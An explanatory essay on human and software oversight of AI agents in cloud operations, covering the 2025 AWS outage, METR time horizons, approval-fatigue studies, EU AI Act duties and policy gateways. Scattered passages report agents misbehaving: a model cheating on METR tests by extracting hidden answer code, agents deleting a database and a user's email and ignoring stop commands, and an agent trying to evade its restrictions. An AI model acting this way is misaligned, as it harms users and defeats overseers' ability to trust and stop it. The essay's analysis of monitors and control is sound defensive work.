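AWS's Northern Virginia region had an outage of more than 14 hours on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a race condition, a fault that appears only when separate processes run in a particular order.

DynamoDB is a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. One piece of software, the DNS Planner, regularly writes a new plan of which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of another, the DNS Enactor, put the plans into effect independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails. On the night of 19 October, the following happened:

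1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor applied one of them and started a clean-up of old plans.
3. The delayed Enactor applied its old plan over the new one. Its check no longer held, but it did not check again.
4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use.

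At 11:48 pm, DynamoDB's regional endpoint lost all its addresses at once, leaving the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. Engineers traced the problem to DNS 50 minutes later and restored all the records by 2:25 am.

No reviewer could have stepped in between the deletion and the loss of the addresses. A reviewer looking at either Enactor's work alone would have found little wrong, since applying a plan and deleting an old one were both routine. Human approval can go out of date just as the Enactor's check did. If an engineer approves an agent's change at 2:00 and the agent makes it at 2:20, other agents may have altered the system by then.

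The outage lasted so long because it spread to EC2, the service that rents out servers, which uses DynamoDB to keep track of its physical machines. When DynamoDB came back, EC2's management software had so many machines to re-register that attempts timed out before they finished, and the retries lengthened the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies before they restricted incoming work and began restarting parts of the management software at 4:14 am.

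By then there was a backlog of network settings, so new servers started without full connections. Automatic health checks failed on healthy machines, so the load-balancing software took working capacity out of service. AWS's monitoring detected this at 6:52 am, and engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 am.

All four pressures appear in this account. The addresses vanished too fast for anyone to react, and the engineers then needed 50 minutes to understand why. Volume became the problem in EC2's queue, and the failure spread from databases to servers to load balancers, each with its own software. The remedies did not carry over from one system to another. Restarting parts of EC2's management software cleared its queue but could not have restored DynamoDB's addresses.

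The outage supports Wiener's claim that human understanding may come too late to prevent harm, but it doesn't show that people lose control for good. Because the lost records could be restored, engineers were able to make a repair that the automation could not. AWS then switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault, and it is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

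AWS, however, does not plan to go back to manual work. Services like DynamoDB maintain hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and AWS calls automation crucial to keeping them up to date. The outage is also a reason to use agents, because an agent that found the DNS fault in five minutes would have saved the engineers 45 minutes. But if that agent could also change the records, it would be another fast process whose timing could clash with the others.

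### How long a task agents can complete

Agents are also taking on longer tasks, which contain more decisions for a reviewer to check. METR measures this with a time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. METR fits a curve to each agent's results, which can be written as

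P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks far longer than those in METR's earlier tests. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Those figures are second-hand and need some caution. METR also found that models did worse where success depends on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on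 Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful.

The earlier measurements were already uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate of a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. A correction described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tests could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

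METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's time-horizon estimate for the model ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and that only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer.

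Even a precise time horizon would not show how well agents do ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained problems that software can score, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work, and that the gap is growing. A 50% success rate is also far too low for unsupervised changes to a live cloud system. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

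A time horizon doesn't measure operating speed either. A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent works for 16 hours. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but it doesn't publish the agents' times. An agent with a short horizon can delete a database in seconds, while one with a week-long horizon may change a live system once a day. The measure also leaves out volume, since METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

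Longer time horizons mainly make an agent's work harder to understand. If an agent finishes in a day what would take an expert a week, a reviewer who checks the work by repeating it also needs a week. Automatic tests can shorten the review when the result is easy to score. Most of METR's tasks are like this, so the rapid growth in time horizons has been measured largely on work that is easiest to check.

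## Human approval and supervision

When people can't review everything an agent does, they can still approve selected actions, watch the agent and step in, or set its policy and check the results, but each of these arrangements fails in a different way.

### In, on and over the loop

A human in the loop must approve an action before the system takes it. A human on the loop watches actions as they happen and can intervene. A human over the loop sets goals and policies beforehand and reviews results afterwards, without following individual actions.

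The difference matters most when nobody responds. An agent that needs approval waits, which is safe unless the delay does harm, for example while customers can't pay. An agent with a human on the loop carries on, so that person has to notice a problem and stop the agent before the damage is complete. Nobody at PocketOS could realistically have done that in nine seconds. A person over the loop receives no request and may learn of a mistake from a weekly report.

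One agent can work under more than one of these arrangements. The Kiro team's agent runs read-only queries without approval but needs a person's approval to make a repair. A customer told that a product keeps a human in the loop therefore needs to ask which actions require approval. Google plans for engineers to design guardrails instead of responding to incidents, which would put them over the loop.

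### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need more than an Approve button to have control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists four things they need: usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. Without these, approval becomes largely a formality. The paper is about much larger dangers than a cloud outage, and its conditions come from reasoning rather than an experiment, but they are easy to apply to a particular case.

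Suppose an alert wakes an engineer at 3 a.m. An agent has found that an online shop's database is slow and proposes switching to a standby copy. The standby is four minutes behind, so the switch would lose every order from those minutes. But the message on her phone describes the standby as healthy and offers two buttons, Approve and Reject.

| Condition | She has it if | She lacks it if |
|---|---|---|
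| Usable evidence | The message gives the four-minute delay and links to the measurement | The message says only that the standby is healthy |
| Time | The shop can run slowly for ten minutes while she checks | The request expires in one minute, or six others are waiting |
| Authority | She may refuse without asking anyone | She must wake a manager before she refuses |
| A way to change the outcome | Rejecting stops the switch, and she can repair the database another way | The switch has already begun, or she no longer knows how to make the repair herself |

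Human oversight can fail if even one of the four conditions is missing. If the message leaves out the delay, the approver may approve the switch in good faith, whatever her authority. The researcher at Meta whose AI assistant deleted her email could see the deletions and had the authority to stop them, but her stop commands had no effect.

At that hour, she can't easily ask a colleague who knows the billing system, and approving is the quickest way back to bed. Her employer must also decide what happens if she sleeps through the alert. The shop stays slow if an unanswered request counts as a refusal, but the agent acts without human review if it counts as approval.

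### Evidence that reviewers miss errors

"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft, describes why people struggle to supervise automated systems. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people the rest, usually monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. Operators then get little practice, although they need unusual skill when they take over, because by then something has gone wrong. Bainbridge also cited vigilance research, which had found that even motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

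Bainbridge argued from earlier research and did not run an experiment, but her argument closely fits cloud operations. If an agent resolves 95 of every 100 incidents, engineers handle only the five hardest and no longer learn from the other 95.

Automation bias has more direct evidence. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which students performed a simulated flight task. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid that pointed out events needing a response. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Some students also followed the aid's wrong advice when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. The comparison shows that the aid changed how carefully the students checked for themselves, though students in a simulator are not professional operators.

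The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) applies this older research to agents and argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user is often also its overseer, so she has to do her own task while judging whether each step the agent takes is correct and safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than she can read them. She approves one request after another until she stops paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. She also does less of the work herself and gradually loses the skill she needs to spot mistakes.

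Adapting to agents will probably be harder than adapting to search engines was. A search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This difference suggests that approval is harder than judging search results, but it doesn't show that overseers get steadily worse. Much of the evidence for declining skill comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot, or from developers' own reports. None of it comes from following cloud engineers through months of work with agents.

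*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published by the coding agent's maker, Anthropic, describes a controlled study of how people respond to approval prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

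Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time. Those who met it after 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time. The drop suggests fatigue, but part of it may arise because people who click quickly also get through more prompts.

These testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake. An engineer responsible for a live database might read more carefully, though one who has just woken up might not. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, since it was replacing the prompts with an AI check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if professional engineers caught four times the testers' 13.6%, they would still miss almost half of the commands.

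Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. Its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93%. These figures are much weaker evidence than the experiment because most commands are safe, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too.

### Oversight saturation

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe how oversight saturation weakens human review. Reviewers trust the agents' output and stop forming their own understanding of the task. Repeated requests make their decisions reflexive, and they may eventually lose interest in the work and then lose the knowledge it requires.

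Reviewers can become overloaded long before anything visibly fails. If they keep up their standards, requests pile up and managers can see the queue. But if they start spending ten seconds on each request instead of five minutes, the queue disappears, and the records show a named person approving every change promptly, just as they would if the review were working well.

Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations set a maximum load for each reviewer at each level of risk. To detect overload, they would track the age of the queue, approvals per hour, the time spent on each request and how often reviewers overrule the agent. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation must slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Under this rule, agents will sometimes work no faster than the organisation's staff.

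Most of these measures are indirect. A request might stay open for ten minutes because the engineer was studying it or because she was away from her desk. Reid and colleagues therefore also recommend planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic's experiment used this method. A cloud team could copy its safest feature by changing only the text of a request, so that approving it has no effect on the live system. Mitchell and colleagues also support planted errors, but warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance.

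Supervision is also harder when several agents work together, because no single log contains all the reasoning behind a decision. Reid and colleagues suggest giving reviewers some completed work and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. Reviewers who can't do this with plenty of time are unlikely to manage it during an outage.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how saturation could reinforce itself. Developers often treat people's approvals as a sign that an agent has done well. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are easier to approve without thought. They present this loop as a possibility and don't demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

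### Fewer approvals, chosen better

Defenders of human approval can reply that these failures come from asking people too often and about the wrong things. If software handled harmless and reversible actions, people would see only the decisions that need their judgement. Reid and colleagues recommend such a division, with human review for actions that are irreversible, novel or high in impact, or that the agent has low confidence in.

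The best evidence for this comes from the same Anthropic data, in which users reject only 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan comes before the work starts and describes the whole job in terms of what the user wants, so a reviewer can compare it with her purpose. A single command may mean little without the steps around it. Reviewing plans also partly addresses Huang's complaint that people approve operations without approving an outcome.

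But the 39% doesn't show that people catch dangerous plans. A user may reject a plan because it's too ambitious or because she has changed her mind. Nobody appears to have repeated the planted-command experiment with plans. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, but an agent may depart from a plan after the user approves it.

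Reducing the number of requests is probably not enough by itself. Even the testers who had seen few prompts missed about five dangerous commands in six. If r is the share of dangerous actions that a rule sends to a person, and d is the share of those that the person catches, then approval stops

S = r × d

of all the dangerous actions. A rule that selects 90% of them achieves little if reviewers catch 17%, since S is then only about 15%. With the same rule and reviewers who catch 70%, S rises to 63%. Better selection raises r, while fewer requests and clearer evidence are supposed to raise d. No published figure for d covers changes to live cloud systems, so a company can find its own value only by testing its reviewers.

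Mitchell and colleagues list other ways to raise d. Reviewers could write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or judge related changes together instead of separately. Employers could rotate staff, have them regularly do the work without AI, and avoid giving approval duties to anyone who benefits from approving, such as the engineer who wants to go back to bed. Earlier research on how people use automated systems supports many of these measures, but Mitchell and colleagues don't test them together on agents. They also cite initial evidence that users dislike designs that reduce their reliance on AI.

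Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which is the kind of work that would be reserved for people under this reply.

### How people loosen limits themselves

People usually give up approvals without companies forcing them to. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use its agents. New users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. One explanation is that they stop approving each action and instead monitor the agent, stepping in when something looks wrong. The figures fit that explanation, but they don't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments.

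Users seem less careful in the settings they choose. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run some commands without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allowed any program written in Python or another language, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Gusto, a payroll software company, told Anthropic that fatigue from permission requests had been pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

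Each decision to switch off an approval can be sensible by itself. An engineer who has approved the same harmless test fifty times gains nothing from approving it again. But if she avoids that prompt by allowing every Python program, she also allows one that deletes a database. The written policy can still require people to approve the agent's actions after its users have switched most approvals off.

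Surveys of network operations show a similar shift toward autonomous action. In May 2026, Bob Laliberte of theCUBE Research asked 330 IT professionals how they use AI in networking decisions. According to TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma*, his earlier surveys had usually found about 20% using it for alerts, 60% for recommendations and 20% for autonomous actions. This time, 28.5% reported autonomous actions. Another 60% had AI recommend actions and a person trigger the automation, 10% used only recommendations and 1.2% only alerts.

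Most of these organisations therefore still relied on a person to start the change. The survey covers networks, not cloud operations generally, and an "autonomous action" could be as small as resetting one connection. Another survey, reported by the network automation vendor Gluware, found that only 3.04% of respondents had deployed AI with access to production network data and systems. The samples and questions evidently differ, so neither figure measures how many cloud agents act without approval.

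Roy Illsley, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told TechTarget that as systems grow, companies will want the human out of the loop because "they're actually slowing down everything". This is the usual reason given for removing people. If agents are valuable because they act in seconds, waiting ten minutes for an engineer removes most of that value. The argument is strongest for frequent, reversible repairs and much weaker for deleting a database, since an agent rarely needs to do that quickly and the delay gives someone a chance to stop it.

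Illsley's view appears to be common among executives. *The End of the Human in the Loop* reports a survey by Extreme Networks, a networking vendor, in which 57% of 200 senior technology executives expected to remove people from the decision loop within a year. Executives may not be the best judges of whether this is safe. In a survey by EMA, a research firm, 47% of participants said their AI network tools give false or mistaken insights somewhat to very often, and engineers and architects were more likely to notice these errors than managers and executives. Among Laliberte's respondents, 59.7% named trust, or the time needed to validate the technology, as the biggest barrier to autonomous action.

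### Meaningful human control

If people give up individual approvals, they might still control the agent through the policies they set. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a way to judge this in 2018, in an account of meaningful human control that grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons. It has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
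- **Tracing:** its actions trace back to at least one person, in its design or use, who understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and who recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible.

On this account, control depends on whether the agent responds to human reasons, not on whether someone approved its action. A tester who approves a dangerous command without reading it doesn't make the agent any more responsive to those reasons. A rule that keeps at least forty of a shop's servers running does, even while everyone is asleep, because it reflects the owner's reason for having servers.

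Suppose a head of operations only sets policy, and her policy lets an agent restart up to five servers an hour. She can understand what the agent might do and foresee most of the consequences, so tracing is plausible. Tracking holds as long as her reasons stay the same. If the shop begins a major sale and she wants no restarts until it ends, the agent will keep restarting servers until someone changes the policy, so she has to keep the policy up to date to stay in control.

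Suppose she tells the agent to repair whatever is slowing the checkout page. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) points out that a user who gives an agent goals also gives it room to decide how to pursue them. Tracking then requires the agent to respect reasons nobody wrote down, such as the need to keep the fraud check on. Tracing also becomes doubtful, because she can't foresee which repairs the agent might choose. Tracing weakens further if the supplier replaces the underlying model, or if an AI drafted the policy and she merely signed it.

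A person who only sets policy can therefore satisfy both conditions when the work is narrow and predictable, but probably not when the agent is making open-ended repairs. The account gives no exact threshold for how much of the agent's behaviour she must be able to foresee, so people can still disagree about it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The law asks a more practical question than the philosophers do. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

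- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article generally requires a person to approve each action, so a human on the loop could be enough. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

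The list covers evidence, authority and ways of changing the outcome, but not how much time the person must have. A regulator could argue that oversight without enough time isn't effective. However, Mitchell and colleagues find that governance frameworks contain little about whether overseers can realistically meet the demands on them at each decision point.

Most cloud operations agents probably fall outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The Act doesn't define agents, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent's legal position depends on its field, its actions and whose rights those actions affect. The paper's table of common agents classifies hiring agents as high-risk. For coding and DevOps agents, which write, test and deploy software, it lists transparency duties and, in some cases, the EU's law on the cybersecurity of digital products.

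Critical infrastructure is an exception. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure. The Act's introductory text gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, and it excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. An agent that restarts web servers is therefore unlikely to count, while one that protects a data centre from fire might. Nannini and colleagues note that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, so cases between these two remain uncertain.

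The duties do not yet apply either. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has moved the start date for the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Critics of human oversight object that the overseer may merely absorb the blame when a system fails. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, a person who takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent protects the system and the company behind it. An engineer who approves hundreds of changes a night is in this position, because her name is on every one.

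Amazon's description of the Cost Explorer interruption as "user error" somewhat resembles such a case, but Amazon was referring to misconfigured access, which people did control. The standby database is a clearer example, since the engineer could have based her approval of the switch only on the evidence that the agent's designers chose to show her.

Article 14 answers part of the objection by making the provider responsible for designing a system that people can oversee. A company also can't meet Article 26 merely by naming an overseer. But these duties don't protect an engineer who supervises a cloud agent outside the high-risk category. If she approves one dangerous command late in a long shift, her employer can blame her, even though 910 of Anthropic's 1,053 testers also approved one.

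## Rules enforced by software outside the agent

Software can check every request an agent makes, at any hour and to the same standard, which a team of reviewers can't do. But people still have to choose the rules, and software enforces a bad rule as reliably as a good one.

### How a gateway handles a request

A gateway is a program that sits between an agent and its tools. A language model can't restart a server by itself. It produces text that names a tool and gives arguments, such as which server to restart, and other software makes the call. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* places the controls at this point, because a model may come up with a harmful action or follow an attacker's instructions hidden in something it reads. A request typically goes through four steps:

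1. The gateway establishes which agent sent the request and, if the agent is working for someone, who that person is.
2. It applies default denial, which means that a request goes ahead only if some rule permits it.
3. It passes the agent, user, tool and arguments to a policy engine, a program that compares them with the written rules.
4. It forwards the request, refuses it, or holds it until a person decides.

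Identity matters because agents often use a person's permissions, as Kiro did in the Cost Explorer case. AWS announced "IAM for Agents" at re:Invent in 2026. According to Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*, it gives each agent its own identity, which other software can verify cryptographically.

Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, proposes combining the agent's identity with that of the person it works for, so that the agent can do only what both are allowed to do. A junior employee then couldn't use a powerful agent to exceed her own authority. The paper describes controls for agents that operate Kubernetes, open-source software that runs applications across many machines. The design assumes that an attacker may have taken over the agent completely, so no control depends on the model behaving well.

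The paper follows one request through the design. An alert reports errors in a checkout service. A read-only agent summarises the logs for a second agent, which plans the repair. The second agent never sees the raw logs, because an attacker could have planted instructions in them. It proposes restarting the service, and the gateway holds the request. An engineer sees who asked, the reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the change. Her approval applies only to that call and expires if unused. Kubernetes then checks the request against its own rules, so a mistake in the gateway's configuration would not necessarily cause harm.

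The gateway has to examine arguments as well as tool names. The tool that adds copies of a service during a busy hour can also reduce the number of copies to zero, which takes the service offline. Podala Narasimha's sample policy permits the tool but refuses a request to set the number of copies to zero.

A gateway can check only the traffic that passes through it. PocketOS's agent deleted the volume with a credential that Railway accepted directly, so a gateway would have helped only if the agent had no other route to Railway. In the Kubernetes design, the agent has network access to the gateway and the model but not to the control plane. AWS's Strands Box, a sandbox (a closed environment for running software) in developer preview, restricts agents in a similar way on a developer's own computer. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), it sends an agent's commands, code, tool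 calls and network traffic through checkpoints that apply one set of rules. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer, said this makes the policy layer "the only way out of the box".

MarketBeat reports that Neha Rungta, AWS's director of applied science, described an experiment in which an agent tried to get around its restrictions and software boundaries outside the agent blocked it. This is AWS's account of its own test, given at its own conference. The result covers only what this agent tried, so it doesn't show how often the boundaries would stop other agents or other attempts.

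### Autonomy by environment

Podala Narasimha sets out which actions should require human involvement, depending on the kind of tool and whether the agent is working in development, in staging or on the live system.

| Kind of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change, or do a dry run | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and merges the proposal |
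| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with notice to people | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

In production, the agent can only read unless a person is involved. The rules therefore ensure human review but don't reduce it. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that this review takes time and causes approval fatigue. Review takes less time in development and staging, where mistakes do less harm.

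Even this small table is easy to mistranslate into rules. The paper's sample gateway policy, which it calls illustrative, permits restarts in production with a person's approval but has no rule permitting them in development. Default denial would therefore block restarts in development, which the table makes automatic. This error is harmless because it blocks too much and a developer would soon complain, but an error that permitted too much might go unnoticed until an agent used it. The paper reports no measurements of how well the design stops attacks or how much it slows the agents.

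### Approvals tied to evidence

An approval can go out of date before the approved change is made, so *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a gateway that ties each approval to evidence. The agent has no credentials and can only propose changes. Software turns each proposal into a contract that states the resources involved, the conditions that must hold before and after the change, and how to reverse it. If the contract passes its checks, the system signs a certificate that ties the contract to the evidence and policy version behind the decision. Only a separate program, called a broker, can change the infrastructure. It verifies the certificate and, immediately before acting, checks that the system still matches the evidence closely enough. For example, it would refuse to open a network port if another agent had substantially changed the firewall since an engineer approved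 the request.

He and Yu decide how much scrutiny a contract C needs with a score:

R(C) = αB(C) + βP(C) + γD(C) + δI(C) + ηU(C)

B is the blast radius, P the extra privileges the action needs, D the sensitivity of the data, I the difficulty of reversing the action and U the uncertainty of the evidence. Engineers set the weights by replaying past incidents and comparing the scores with experts' judgements. A weighted sum can hide a serious danger. For example, deleting one small, irreplaceable database would score high on I but low on B and P, so its total could be moderate. To guard against this, He and Yu let policy require stronger checks for a whole class of actions, whatever the score.

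The paper tests a prototype with 2,500 admission attempts, using 500 labelled contracts, and calls the results preliminary. The tests measured things such as delay and correct routing, so they don't show that the design prevents outages in a working cloud. The design also trusts its sources of evidence, so if a compromised but authorised source signs false data, the certificate will be based on that data.

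### From AgentCore Policy to Greenlight

AWS has moved in a year from checking single requests to offering proofs about an agent's behaviour. AgentCore is its platform for building and running agents. In December 2025, Amazon announced Policy in AgentCore, which lets teams limit what agents can do with tools. Once a customer attaches a policy to an AgentCore gateway, the gateway blocks everything that the policy doesn't permit. It also shows the agent only those tools that the policy would allow in at least some cases.

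Customers write these policies in Cedar, a language AWS developed for deciding who may do what. Cedar evaluates each request separately, and the same request always gets the same result. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to what the agent did earlier. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives examples of rules teams want, such as keeping a running total under a limit or contacting nobody outside the company after reading confidential data. Strands Box, released in October, uses the same language.

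AWS announced Greenlight, in preview, on 1 December 2026. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a language model drafts policies from a company's documents and logs, automated reasoning checks them for conflicts and for routes to resources the agent shouldn't reach, and people approve the result. An AgentCore gateway or Strands Box then enforces the policies.

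AWS makes strong claims for the service. ITWeb quotes Garman as saying that mathematical logic proves there is no "way an agent can break a specified rule". *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) quotes an AWS director as saying that customers get "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement". Whether these claims are true depends on exactly what the software proves.

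### Searching for a request that should be impossible

Automated reasoning uses mathematical logic to prove that a property holds in every case a model covers, or to find a case where it fails. Applied to a policy, it works as a search. Let permit(r) mean that the policy permits request r, and let safe(r) mean that r satisfies a safety property the team has chosen. The software looks for a request with

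permit(r) and not safe(r)

If the software finds a request that the policy allows but that violates the property, that request is a counterexample, and the team can see exactly where the policy fails. If the software shows that no such request can exist, it has proved that the policy enforces the property.

Suppose a team wants an agent to delete only those storage volumes that carry the tag "staging". The policy contains two rules:

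- Rule A: the agent may delete any volume tagged "staging".
- Rule B: the agent may perform any operation on resources in the checkout project.

A colleague wrote Rule B months earlier so that the agent could maintain the checkout service. Each rule looks reasonable by itself. But the search returns a request to delete a volume that belongs to the checkout project and is tagged "production", which Rule B permits even though the property forbids it.

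The team adds Rule C, which forbids deleting any volume whose tag isn't "staging". In Cedar, a rule that forbids always overrides one that permits. The software searches again for a request that is both permitted and unsafe, and proves that none can exist, because an unsafe request would have to delete a volume with some other tag and Rule C blocks every such request. The proof holds for any number of volumes, including those not yet created. Ordinary testing would have found the original flaw only if someone had thought to try deleting a production volume in that particular project.

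A proof does not give a probability; as AWS puts it, "the proof either exists or it does not." Automated reasoning is useful because it covers all the scenarios in the model at once, while testing examines single scenarios. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) gets the method backwards when it reports AWS's view as being that a policy shown to hold in one scenario can be trusted in any.

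AWS has used the method successfully on problems of this kind for more than a decade, for example to tell customers who can reach their resources and whether a storage bucket is open to the internet. Those questions have exact answers that depend on written settings. Questions about what an agent will cause over an hour of work are much harder to state.

### Safe requests in an unsafe order

Rule C restricts only deletions, so Rule B still lets the agent change tags in the checkout project. The agent can therefore delete a production volume in two steps:

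| Step | Tag before the step | Request | Why the policy permits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production | Change the tag to "staging" | Rule B permits it, and no rule forbids changing tags |
| 2 | Staging | Delete the volume | Rules A and B permit it, and Rule C doesn't apply |

The proof is still correct. The volume had the tag "staging" when the agent deleted it, so neither request violates the property. The agent might do this without a bad motive, if it mistakes the volume for a leftover from a test and corrects the label before deleting it. This is another case where an action is permitted but not acceptable, even though the policy has passed a mathematical check.

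The team's actual goal was a property of the whole run: no volume tagged "production" when the task began should be gone when it ends. Proving this requires a model that also describes how each action changes the system. The software then searches for a possible starting state from which a sequence of permitted actions would delete such a volume. If the model included tag changes, the software would find the two steps above.

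The simplest fix is to stop the agent from changing tags. If nobody else changes them during the task either, the volume has the same tag at deletion as it did at the start, and the proof about single requests is enough. More generally, a rule that relies on a label is only as strong as the limits on who can change the label. AWS's article on Cedar makes a related distinction between data the model controls and data it doesn't. In its example of a retailer's discounts, the model supplies the order quantity, but the customer's membership tier comes from a signed token that the model can't alter.

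The team could instead write a Dogwood rule that forbids deleting a volume if the agent has recently changed its tag. Rules that consider an agent's earlier actions also catch mistakes that no check on a single request could. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, gives the example of an agent that looks up a customer, gets the account number wrong and sends money to a stranger. Each request looks valid on its own, so a rule has to compare the account numbers in both to find the error.

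Such rules have limits. AWS's *Temporal policies*, part of the product's documentation, explains that each session has its own history, which starts empty, and that the caller supplies the session's identifier. An agent that changed the tag in one session could therefore delete the volume in the next. A rule can use at most the last 24 hours of history, and each policy engine can hold at most 25 such policies. The rules also don't control requests between AWS accounts or regions, although a large company's agents may work across many accounts.

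The greater drawback is that Dogwood's rules about history, as released in August, don't work with Cedar's tools for automated reasoning. InfoQ reports that this is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. A team could get proofs about single requests, but could only enforce its rules about sequences, not prove anything about them. Greenlight may narrow this gap. Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* describes it as checking combinations of possible tool calls and showing any path that breaks a rule. It is unclear how long those paths can be, or how much of a customer's cloud the model represents.

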